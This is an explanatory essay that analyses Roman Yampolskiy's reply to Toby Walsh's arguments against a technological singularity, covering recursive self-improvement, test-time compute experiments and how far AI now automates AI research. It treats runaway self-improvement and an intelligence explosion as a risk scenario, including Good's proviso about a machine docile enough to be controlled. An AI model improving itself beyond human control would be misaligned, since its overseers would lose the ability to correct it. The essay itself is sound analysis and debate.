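# Yampolskiy's "The Singularity May Be Near": the reply to Toby Walsh

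## What did Walsh argue, and what was Yampolskiy answering?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment at which machines become able to raise their own intelligence and then far surpass human intelligence. In a short 2016 paper, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, gave six arguments against a singularity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered all six the following year in another short paper, *The Singularity May Be Near*. Their views were close. Walsh thought a singularity improbable but not impossible, and Yampolskiy (2017) reached "similar conclusions" while giving more weight to the chance that it happens.

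Walsh and Yampolskiy were both examining an argument from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, presumably including one better than itself. There would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Walsh left this proviso out when quoting Good, but the science fiction author Vernor Vinge kept it in the essay *Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

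Good's premises don't fully support the word "unquestionably." They make it plausible that the first machine can design a better one, but they don't establish how much better the next machine will be, how long it will take to build, or whether each improvement will be as large as the last. Most of Walsh's doubts concern those later improvements.

Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) defined an RSI system as one that not only gets better with time but "gets better at getting better". Good's worry is still current. In September 2026, *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

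### What Walsh doubted

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defined the singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself to be more intelligent, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. By this definition, a machine could be superintelligent, meaning better than humans in all intellectual domains, without a singularity. It might reach that level slowly, through human effort, and then stay roughly there.

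Walsh predicted superhuman AI in "30 or 40 years", and said that many of his colleagues did too, but he doubted that its self-improvement would run away. He wrote that we might have to program much of a superhuman machine "painfully ourselves", in which case the effect on the economy and society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists had forecast. He still expected large effects on work and war. In a later excerpt from his book *2062* on Scroll.in, he gave a longer timetable, putting computers that match humans at least half a century away. He was still writing about the subject when The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026) announced a talk on his new book, *God AI*.

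Other people use the word "singularity" much more loosely, which makes it easy to misread what Walsh denied. Logan and Braga (2020), who edited the special issue that eventually carried Yampolskiy's reply, define it in *AI and the Singularity* as the notion that computers can exceed human intelligence. Walsh believed in the singularity in that sense. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that we are already "in the singularity". *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes this. On Walsh's definition, Altman's remark would be true only if a machine were redesigning itself and its intelligence were growing exponentially as a result.

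Before his main arguments Walsh raised two mathematical quibbles. One is that a technological singularity, as most people describe it, is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. The function 1/(1−t) has a real one at t = 1. It starts at 1 when t = 0, reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the value grows without limit before t ever gets to 1. This is hyperbolic growth. The exponential function 2^t takes the same time over every doubling. It becomes enormous, but at any date you care to name it is still a finite number with a finite slope. (There is also ground in between, as Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: some growth is faster than exponential and still never becomes infinite at a finite date.)

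Walsh's other quibble is that whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose intelligence grows as 2^t. On a logarithmic scale where each unit is a doubling, the same machine scores 1, 2, 3, 4 at successive dates, so its growth is linear.

The point about infinity offers little reassurance, since a machine whose intelligence doubled every month would surpass people without ever becoming infinite. The point about scales is more serious, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Walsh set this problem aside by assuming that intelligence can be measured and that a singularity means exponential growth on an "appropriate and reasonable scale". He needed that assumption as much as his opponents did, because a forecast that gains will shrink also depends on how one measures them.

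Walsh's six arguments, under his own names for them, run as follows.

1. Fast thinking dog: speed alone does not bring intelligence, and a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.
2. Anthropocentric: human intelligence is one region of a wide spectrum, so there is no reason to suppose that passing it sets off rapid growth.
3. Meta-intelligence: the ability to do a task is different from the ability to improve one's ability to do it.
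4. Diminishing returns: a machine might improve itself for ever and still never pass a fixed ceiling, because each gain is smaller than the last.
5. Limits of intelligence: physical laws, and perhaps other limits that emerge in complex systems, constrain any thinking machine.
6. Computational complexity: some problems grow harder faster than even exponential improvement can cope with, and no conventional computer can solve the undecidable ones at all.

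He called the third "one of the strongest", and allowed that the sixth may be a special case of the fifth.

### How the exchange came about

Yampolskiy wrote on the subject before Walsh did. He posted *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity* on the preprint server arXiv on 23 February 2015 and published it as two papers at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Berlin that July. Walsh presented his paper in February 2016 at a workshop on AI and ethics in Phoenix, Arizona. Yampolskiy posted his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, on arXiv fifteen months later, on 31 May 2017.

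Walsh's paper also came out in *AI Magazine*. PhilArchive, an index of philosophical writing, dates the issue to 2017. The text hardly changed, though Walsh added an abstract that defines the singularity in terms of machines that "can recursively self improve" and cut a remark that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities. Neither version mentions Yampolskiy, but Yampolskiy's acknowledgements thank Walsh for "encouraging and supporting work on this paper".

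The reply reached a journal a year later. Yampolskiy posted a preprint of *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018) on a second server in June 2018, and *Information* published the final version, Yampolskiy (2018), as a commentary on 27 July, 22 days after receiving it. The piece was an odd fit for its special issue, which had invited authors to support or criticise a lead paper in which the editors argued that computers will never be smarter than the people who make them. Yampolskiy doesn't cite that paper, and Walsh, whom he was answering, thought the opposite.

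The six replies differ only in wording between the arXiv and journal texts. The one important addition is in the introduction, where Yampolskiy now paraphrases Walsh's opening paragraph. Walsh had described the singularity there as the time when machine intelligence "starts to run away", but in the paraphrase it becomes the time when AI can "take over AI research". These are different events, because AI could do all the research in the field and progress could still be slow if the remaining problems were hard enough. That is close to the possibility Walsh was defending. In the warning that Stan reported, the two are separate, with automated research as the possible cause and the explosion as the possible result.

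A smaller addition makes the journal text fairer to Walsh. The arXiv text quotes only his claim that human intelligence is "nothing special", which sounds like a remark about human dignity. The journal text adds that he meant human intelligence is not a point beyond which intelligence rises rapidly.

### How well the two papers match

In the first part of the reply, Yampolskiy pairs each of Walsh's arguments with a passage from his own 2015 paper. He concludes that the papers contain "an almost identical set of arguments" against the singularity, and he calls this a "successful replication" that lends weight to their shared conclusions. In the second part, he criticises both Walsh's arguments and his own. He refers to himself in the third person throughout.

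In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy divides software that changes itself into three kinds. The weakest is modification, where a program rewrites its code without getting any better at its job, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. The second is improvement, where a program tunes itself to perform better but keeps much the same basic algorithm. His standard example is genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. He also describes running an optimising program on its own source code, which might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The strongest kind is recursive improvement, or RSI proper, in which a system can repeatedly replace its whole algorithm, with each version better than the last at designing the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of this kind in 2015.

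The paper then has a separate section of arguments against RSI. Only two of the six matching passages come from it, though one would expect all six to if the two authors had made the same case. Those two, on the limits of intelligence and on computational complexity, match well. Both men point to physical limits on any computer and observe that no amount of intelligence solves an unsolvable problem.

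The other four are weaker, and the weakest is diminishing returns. Yampolskiy quotes his own 2015 paper as saying that after the "low-hanging fruit" has gone, improvements become rarer and less significant. In that paper, the sentence describes the middle kind of software, which tunes itself without recursion. A few paragraphs earlier, he had written that a true RSI system is "theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns". Walsh's argument was about the machines that are supposed to produce a singularity, so the theory reported in the 2015 paper contradicts Walsh.

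The passage beside the meta-intelligence argument reports the philosopher David Chalmers's argument *for* superintelligence, which is that if each AI can build a slightly more capable successor, enough generations will lead to a superintelligent one. Yampolskiy adds only that Chalmers assumes the proportionality thesis, according to which more intelligence brings proportionately more capacity to design the next AI. One can read that as a hint of where the argument might fail, but Walsh was criticising Chalmers himself under this heading. The 2015 paper's section of objections mentions one that is very nearly Walsh's point, but Yampolskiy didn't use it. This is what Chalmers called the correlation obstacle, the possibility that the abilities we would like to amplify do not go together with the ability to design better software.

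With the fast thinking dog, Walsh doubted that speed adds intelligence. Yampolskiy's passage is meant to echo Walsh, but it is about what counts as RSI. He argues that buying more memory improves a system's performance but doesn't make the system better at improving itself, whereas inventing a faster type of memory would. He then comments that "performance" here means intelligence, and that a faster system would score higher on timed IQ tests, which contradicts Walsh's point.

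In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed to start RSI, "but we can speculate" that it is about human level, which is roughly the assumption Walsh was attacking. He then came closer to Walsh's view, saying that human level might not be enough, since human programmers have access to their own DNA and still can't work out how it produces their intelligence. The arXiv reply quotes the passage with "speculate" changed to "argue", in square brackets to mark the change. The journal version drops the brackets, which makes "we can argue" look like the original wording.

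The 2015 paper also contains many objections that Walsh does not make, several of them from logic. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, which is a problem for a program that needs proof that its rewritten version will still reason correctly. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether an arbitrary program has a property such as high intelligence. Other objections are more practical. Small bugs could pile up over the generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. A mind might also be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain.

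"Almost identical" is therefore a considerable overstatement, and "replication" is the wrong word even for the parts that match. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment collects new data, but Walsh and Yampolskiy were both working from Good and from the same 2010 article by Chalmers. Two readers of the same literature will raise some of the same doubts whether or not the doubts are sound.

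This affects how to read the second part of the reply, where Yampolskiy seems to give up arguments he once held. He gives up very little on diminishing returns, because part of his answer to Walsh is that a self-improving system may get better at finding improvements, and he had already defined RSI that way in 2015.

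## Does faster thinking add intelligence, and is human intelligence a threshold?

Electronic hardware is much faster than brain tissue, and people who expect a singularity often cite this as a reason. Walsh argued in response that a dog would still be unlikely to play chess, however much its brain was sped up. He adapted the example from Vinge, who believed in the singularity and had used a sped-up dog to distinguish minds that are merely faster from minds that are better.

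Walsh granted that faster computers help AI by letting machines learn sooner and from more data. But he argued that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. In the excerpt from *2062* on Scroll.in, he adds that a faster-thinking dog would still lack complex language and would still dream of squirrels and sticks, only more quickly.

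Lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, though. A dog that thought a thousand times faster, in a world that kept pace with it, would gain a lifetime of experience within a week. If it still couldn't play chess, that would be because a dog's brain can't learn chess from experience. The argument is about the mind's design, since speed gives a mind more of what it can already do.

### Yampolskiy's replies

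Yampolskiy granted that the argument "intuitively makes sense", but said that experiments are better evidence than intuition. He pointed out that trainers have taught animals to use sign language and do some basic maths, and that people with learning disabilities, once considered a "lost cause", have learned very complex behaviours through different teaching methods and longer training. These cases are a good reason not to underestimate a learner, but the improvement came from more and better teaching, not from faster thinking, and the people already had human brains.

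Yampolskiy then suggested that a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game of chess, because its neural network is very similar to ours. More training is not the same as more speed, but a fast enough computer could give a simulated dog those thousands of years of training in an afternoon. The training still might not work, and Yampolskiy gave no evidence that it would beyond the similarity of the brains. He considered the objection that language and some other abilities depend on brain structures a dog largely lacks, so that it would need millions of years of evolution instead. Evolution would change the dog's brain, which is Walsh's point. Yampolskiy answered that brain structures are much more general than they look, and cited research on people "missing most of their brain" with near-normal abilities.

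The research is a 2007 case report in *The Lancet*, *Brain of a white-collar worker*, by Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier. The patient was a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. As a baby he had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* recounts that scans showed hugely swollen fluid-filled cavities and only a thin sheet of brain tissue pressed against the skull. His IQ was 75, with 84 on the verbal part and 70 on the performance part. On the usual scale about one person in twenty scores below 75, so "near normal" is generous. He held a job and raised a family, but the score suggests a real impairment.

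The claim that most of his brain was missing is also doubtful. Feuillet told New Scientist that the reduction looked like more than 50 to 75 per cent, but that the team had not used software to measure the volume. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Man Living with 10% of His Brain?* (2016), argues that the brain was "mostly all still there", because tissue can survive a great deal of slow compression, and that the man's low IQ is in proportion to the damage. *Life without a brain* (Ferris, Cai and colleagues, 2019) supports the idea that such scans can mislead. It describes an old rat with extreme hydrocephalus, much of whose cortex had thinned to a ribbon, but whose total cortical volume was only 7% below that of other rats its age. The rat moved normally and had a normal spatial memory, though it huddled in a corner when given objects to explore.

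Compression is probably not the full explanation either. *Regulation of brain fluid volumes and pressures*, a physiology review, reports general agreement that advanced hydrocephalus destroys a lot of white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, and that most of the loss is permanent. In *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) thought that grey matter looked largely intact in scans of this kind while white matter seemed to be missing. Neuroskeptic knew of no detailed post-mortem study that could establish how much was missing.

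Yampolskiy could have chosen a stronger example. Forsdyke (2014), in *Long-term memory*, retells the cases of the British paediatrician John Lorber, who said that fluid filled 95% of the skull in 60 of his patients and that half of these had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. But Lorber never published these findings in a scientific journal, and he couldn't say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150. (Forsdyke takes the cases as a reason to consider that memories might be stored outside the body, which is a fringe view.)

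Even if every detail were right, the hydrocephalus cases would show only that a *human* brain can reorganise itself around an injury that begins in infancy. The dog has a healthy brain of a different design, and the cases don't show what that design could learn.

Yampolskiy's next example is the Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, which is not fast enough for live speech recognition, "but if you speed it up it is." This is true, because a faster processor can produce in time an answer that would otherwise come too late. But the example assumes that somebody has already written the speech recognition program. Without that program, a 286 would not recognise speech at any speed, and a dog likewise lacks the ability to play chess, however fast it thinks.

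Walsh's own article contains a better argument for Yampolskiy, from the history of speech recognition. Walsh quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that neural networks had not broken records in continuous speech earlier because "they were not big enough". Faster processors made it practical to train bigger networks on more data, and those networks were better programs. So computing power can add ability when people use it to train a new system, though Walsh's claim holds for running the *same* system faster.

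Yampolskiy is right that a faster thinker would score higher on a timed IQ test. Some of the gain would be real, because solving problems quickly is useful. But speed only helps with questions that the person would have answered correctly given more time. Even someone who thought infinitely fast would only get the score they would have had with no time limit, and the dog would still score zero because it couldn't answer any of the questions.

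Yampolskiy concluded that the argument will remain "nothing but speculation" until someone can experiment on an accurately simulated dog. His own example of a dog given thousands of years of lessons is also speculation. Nobody has simulated a dog, but researchers can now run a similar experiment on language models.

### Can a weaker model catch up by thinking for longer?

A language model's abilities are fixed once its training ends, but its users can let it reason for longer, or have it try several times and keep one answer. Extra speed would allow more reasoning or more tries in the same time. If speed could substitute for intelligence, a weaker model with enough extra computing should match a stronger one.

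In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 350 tasks. They gave five cheaper models up to four times the budget of a single answer and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The models used the extra budget to make further attempts, choose among them, or criticise and revise the first answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best overall of the five, with the following results.

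| Tasks | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with extra budget | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (60) | 76.7% | 86.7% | 95.0% |
| Competitive programming (100) | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Multi-step work in apps (160) | 48.7% | 51.2% | 92.5% |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 10% | 10% | 43.3% |

In maths the extra computing closed just over half the gap, but it cost more per problem than asking Opus (about 18 cents against 10). In the apps it closed almost none of the gap, and when Flash stopped every two steps to review its work, its score fell to 34.4%. On the command-line tasks two other models, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next, scored zero both with one attempt and with the extra budget. These figures are rough, since each model tried each task only once under each method and there were only 30 command-line tasks.

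In programming, by contrast, Flash beat Opus without any help. Making two attempts instead of one raised a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 91% to 97%, ahead of Opus, and raised GLM-5 from 66% to 81%. Each problem came with public examples, so it was possible to run both programs and keep the one that passed more of them. When the models instead had to judge among three of their own programs, they did worse on average than with a single answer, largely because the judging step often failed to return a choice. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) also reports that in coding, eight attempts by models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) can match or beat one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model.

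Simple arithmetic explains this pattern. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 34% for eight attempts and over 99% for a hundred. If its chance on each attempt is 0%, more attempts won't help.

Somebody then has to pick out the right answer. Suppose an automatic check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. If a model is right 5% of the time, then in a hundred attempts about 5 right answers pass and so do 9 or 10 wrong ones, so only about a third of the answers that pass are right. More attempts don't change that proportion, and a stronger model that is right half the time on its first attempt does better. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded more generally that when checks are imperfect,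 no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. They also found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests.

The evidence that stronger models gain more from extra computing is mixed. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that among models that handle both images and text, small ones gained the most and sometimes beat larger ones. But these small models could already follow instructions well, which fits the account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). In that account, extra computing helps most at medium skill, because a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures and a very strong one has little left to gain.

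Walsh's dog is the extreme case of a mind that is too weak, so he was probably right about it. But the dog may not be a fair stand-in for the machines in Good's argument, because Good started from a machine that is already better than people at designing machines. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) raise this difficulty in their discussion of Walsh in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, where they mention brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. An emulation run faster would be a fast-thinking human, with the right program already in place. They also cite Bostrom's estimate that an artificial mind might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would give it more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. It might never have a deeper thought than a person could, but it would get through an enormous amount of research, and each round of improvement might take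 less time. Their other reply is that a machine might have better mental representations than ours, but that is a difference in design, and Walsh was only talking about speed.

### Is human intelligence a tipping point?

The philosopher Bostrom predicted in 2002 that once machines matched humans, they would soon surpass us. Walsh asked why the human level, rather than some other, should set off rapid growth. Intelligence runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and humans vary, so he also asked whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the smartest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we had thought, and Walsh expected us to learn the same about our intelligence from AI.

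The argument from history is weak, because the Earth's place in the solar system is not evidence of where the thresholds in machine design lie. There is also a reason to care about the human level that doesn't depend on human dignity. Humans have been designing AI, and a machine as good at it as they are could help with that work.

Walsh considered a version of this reply, that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence, and said that it "supposes its conclusion". It assumes that we are clever enough to build a machine that is clever enough to start a singularity, which is the point in dispute. Walsh was right that this assumption needs independent evidence, because even if we built a machine smarter than ourselves, it might not be able to build one smarter than itself. But calling the reply circular would be a little harsh, since such evidence could exist.

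Walsh never ruled out a tipping point at some other level, and in *2062* he considered where it could be. He argued that it is unlikely to be below human intelligence, because we could then probably simulate such a machine today and use the simulation to build a smarter one, which would start the process. Any tipping point must therefore be at our level or above it. If it is far above, we may not be smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

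This argument is clever but has gaps. Being smarter than something doesn't mean knowing how to simulate it. We are smarter than mice, but we can't write down how a mouse's mind works. A simulation could also be far too slow if people had to work through the machine's steps by hand. And the argument depends on a single scale on which the machine is below us, although Walsh says in the same excerpt that human intelligence can't be measured on one. A machine could be worse than people at most things and better at designing AI. Flash beat Opus at programming but got a tenth of the command-line tasks right, which shows how uneven one system's abilities can be. Yampolskiy had been more cautious in 2015, when he wrote that a self-improving system below human level can't be excluded.

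Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh on this point rests on the Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if you write the other machine's rules on its tape. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following rules with unlimited time and paper. A person with the same resources could also compute whatever a Turing machine can, by following its rules. Yampolskiy concluded that a mind at the human level is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, and he considered such machines very special because of what they can do. He said that this, rather than anthropocentric bias, is why some experts think the human level is special. He added that it is still an open question whether the thesis can be proved.

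The reply fails even if the thesis is true. The equivalence covers what a person could compute with what Yampolskiy calls "infinite computational resources", which nobody has. It doesn't cover how long the work takes or whether the person would ever think of doing it, and those are most of what we mean by intelligence.

Very simple systems can also be universal. Rule 110 is a universal system made of a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Yampolskiy's Intel 286 would be universal too if it had unlimited memory. If universality were the tipping point, ordinary computers would have passed it decades ago, yet no intelligence explosion followed.

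Universality also doesn't give a machine any ability to design better minds. It guarantees only that the machine could run the program for a superintelligence if somebody supplied it, given enough time and memory, and finding that program is the hard part. You could in principle work through the program with a pencil, without understanding any of it, and you wouldn't become superintelligent. The thesis arguably counts against a tipping point at the human level, since it puts the 286, the human and the superintelligence in the same class.

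Everitt and colleagues give a more promising answer, borrowing from the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three stages. In bacteria, evolution produced both the hardware and the software. In humans it produced the hardware, but we can redesign some of our software, as children do at school. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at least as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks, could have both its hardware and software redesigned, which might allow very rapid development. On this view, an intelligence explosion may begin at "a critical level of self-improvement capability", whether or not that level coincides with human intelligence.

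Put so generally, this is close to saying that runaway improvement starts when a machine is good enough at improving itself. "Good enough" needs an independent test, and the natural one is whether the machine can do AI research. A single machine might not even be necessary. Everitt and colleagues also report the researcher Eric Drexler's suggestion that a collection of AI tools, taking over more and more of AI development, could become superhumanly intelligent as a whole without containing any agent that pursues its own goals. This kind of threshold doesn't depend on humans being special, and researchers can measure it.

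## Can an AI that is good at tasks also improve AI?

In his meta-intelligence argument, Walsh said that people who expect a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A machine might learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities and still be unable to improve its own learning algorithm.

Recent history supported Walsh's argument when he made it. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but mostly because people used bigger networks and more data. "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves," Walsh wrote, and any progress in the algorithms had come from people thinking hard about them. In *2062*, his example was Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than humans. It still takes as long to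 learn Mandarin as it always did, because being good at transcription doesn't improve the underlying algorithm.

Walsh's other example is people, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Scores on intelligence tests have risen over the past century (the "Flynn effect"), but slowly, and learning a second language is as painful for most of us as it ever was. In the Scroll.in excerpt, though, he says that humans, unlike Deep Speech 2, become better learners as they learn new tasks. These views are consistent if the improvement is modest, but then people have some of the ability he is asking about, and a machine might have more of it.

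Walsh's distinction between being good at a task and being able to improve AI is easy to defend for Deep Speech 2, because transcribing Mandarin has little to do with designing learning algorithms. It is much harder to defend for a system that is good at programming, running experiments and deciding what to try next, since improving AI consists of those tasks.

### Chalmers's chain of machines

Walsh illustrates the confusion with a sentence by Chalmers, who wrote that if we produce a human-level AI by machine learning, "soon after we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" and so reach an AI more intelligent than any human. The sentence doesn't really contain the confusion, because "we" refers to people. Chalmers wasn't inferring that a machine can improve itself because it is good at other things. Walsh makes a better objection when he says that progress in learning algorithms had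 been neither especially rapid nor easy, so "soon" needs an argument.

The machine's own abilities matter in Chalmers's main argument, which uses mathematical induction. Induction proves a claim for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. In Yampolskiy's summary, Chalmers starts with a machine, AI0, that can produce a slightly more capable machine, AI1. If AI1 can do the same, it produces AI2, and so on, until some machine AIn is superintelligent.

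Even if AI0 can design a better machine, AI1, it doesn't follow that AI1 can do the same, because AI1 has to improve on a better machine than AI0 did. Chalmers fills this gap with the proportionality thesis, that design capacity rises in step with intelligence. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1^n times the starting level, which is 2.6 times after ten generations and more than 100 times after 49. Now suppose the machines become more intelligent but no better at design, so each adds the same amount that AI0 added. Intelligence is then 1 + 0.1n times the starting level, which is 2 times after ten generations and 5.9 times after 49. If better machines are also harder to design, the chain might stop much earlier.

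Walsh's argument is best read as a denial of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers explicitly assumes that skill at tasks is linked to skill at improving AI, so he doesn't confuse the two, but the link remains an assumption. The induction also leaves out how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Even if every step works, at ten years per step the chain would reach superintelligence without much of an explosion.

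### Yampolskiy's reply

Yampolskiy argued that a superintelligent system is, by definition, better than humans in all domains, including AI research. It could then improve its successor up to whatever limits physics or theory impose. He concluded that if intelligence can be improved, a superintelligent system will improve it.

It is hard for Walsh to reject the premise, because he predicted superhuman AI himself. If he meant a machine that is better than us at everything, he had already granted that it would be better at AI research. He could still answer that being better than human researchers might not be enough. If the next improvement is extremely hard to find, a machine twice as good as we are at looking for it may still not find it.

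The definition also leaves open how fast AI will improve before superintelligence. If people do all the work of building the first superintelligent system, progress up to that point could be as slow as Walsh expected. If weaker machines are to build it, they have to become good at AI research before they are good at everything, and we can't establish by definition whether they will.

Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on whether intelligence can be improved, which he admitted "remains a speculation". For that reason he called Walsh's objection "probably the strongest of all presented objections". This concession doesn't quite address what Walsh said, since Walsh doubted that a machine good at tasks would be good at improving itself but never said that improvement was impossible. It does fit what Yampolskiy wrote in 2015, that the "fundamental open problem of RSI research" is whether any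 system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

Yampolskiy ended the reply with a list of advantages that might let a machine succeed anyway. It can work without breaks or sleep and use knowledge from every discipline. It can also be copied and given more memory and processors, and its code can be edited far more quickly than DNA. This weakens Walsh's comparison with human learners, who can't copy their brains or test changes on the copies.

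An AI's biggest advantage is probably that it can be copied. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Hinton and Bengio, points out that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and development, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Being able to edit itself helps an AI less than it seems to, because most of what a neural network can do lies in billions of numbers learned in training. A program can change any of them instantly, but it is hard to know which change would help.

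### Does a system have to understand itself?

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper contains objections that would have helped Walsh here, and the reply doesn't answer them. One, which he called the "Munchausen obstacle", is that the least complex system able to improve itself might already be too complex to understand itself. Getting smarter could make this worse, because a more complex system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself. A system that began with a complete understanding of itself could lose it as it improved.

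A related problem is self-simulation. A system needs all its memory to hold a full model of itself, which leaves none to record what the model does. If it writes to external memory, that memory becomes part of the system, so the model has to include it too, and so on without end.

You can improve something without understanding it completely, though both objections assume you can't. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and engineers train networks whose workings they can't fully explain. A system could change a copy of itself, test the copy and keep it if it does better. Yampolskiy's example of a program that optimises its own source code doesn't need a complete model of itself.

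Nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level, a problem the 2015 paper also raises. This matters less when a simple measurement is enough, such as how fast a piece of code runs.

The paper also mentions an argument that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The claim is true, up to a small constant, for a program with no outside input, because the program already contains everything needed to produce its output. Yampolskiy reports a related proof by Matt Mahoney, in which the complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than log n. The first version and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth version, and even a number as large as a million takes only 20 binary digits to write.

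Yampolskiy took Mahoney's result to imply that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice. But complexity in this sense is a poor measure of ability. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead will play much better than one that looks two moves ahead, though the two programs may differ by a single number. The proof's closed program is also not a good model of AI systems, because developers feed new data and experimental results into them.

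Finally, Yampolskiy attempted to prove that intentional RSI is impossible. Suppose a program R can't solve some problem X, but can solve it after modifying its own code. Since R made the modification, the modification could count as part of how R solves X. But then R could solve X all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it produces.

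The proof doesn't work because "can solve" has two meanings. If it means that R can solve X with its present code in a reasonable time, then R can lack the ability now and gain it later without contradiction. If it also covers whatever R could solve after rewriting itself, then assuming that R can't solve X means assuming that no rewriting will ever help, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. The informal version would also imply that chess programs can't beat the people who wrote them, which is false.

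A similar but true claim is that a universal machine with unlimited time and memory can't solve any new problems by modifying itself, because it could have simulated the modified version from the start. But, like the Church–Turing thesis, this claim doesn't cover how long the computation takes. Yampolskiy doesn't seem to have relied on the proof either, because he ended the 2015 paper by saying that the debate over whether RSI is possible would continue.

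### What AI now does in AI research

In 2015 Yampolskiy also described a hybrid system, in which human scientists and AI programs improve AI together. He thought a limited version already existed, but wouldn't call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves weren't getting better. The programs now do far more of the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for this growing delegation to AI and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, where no human needs to intervene.

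Yampolskiy's test for recursive self-improvement was whether a system gets better at improving itself. A laboratory could pass this test with a full human staff, or fail it while fully automated if its progress were slow and steady. So three claims need separate evidence: that AI helps build AI, that it does so without people, and that each improved system is better at making the next improvement.

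AI already helps to develop AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

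The discussion of a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows why the eightfold figure is hard to interpret. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, then instant coding would at most double the code they produce. An eightfold increase means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the new code needs less of it.

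Staff estimates aren't much more reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. But even a much smaller gain would mean that Walsh's description of deep learning is out of date, since it credits every improvement to the algorithms to people's own intelligence.

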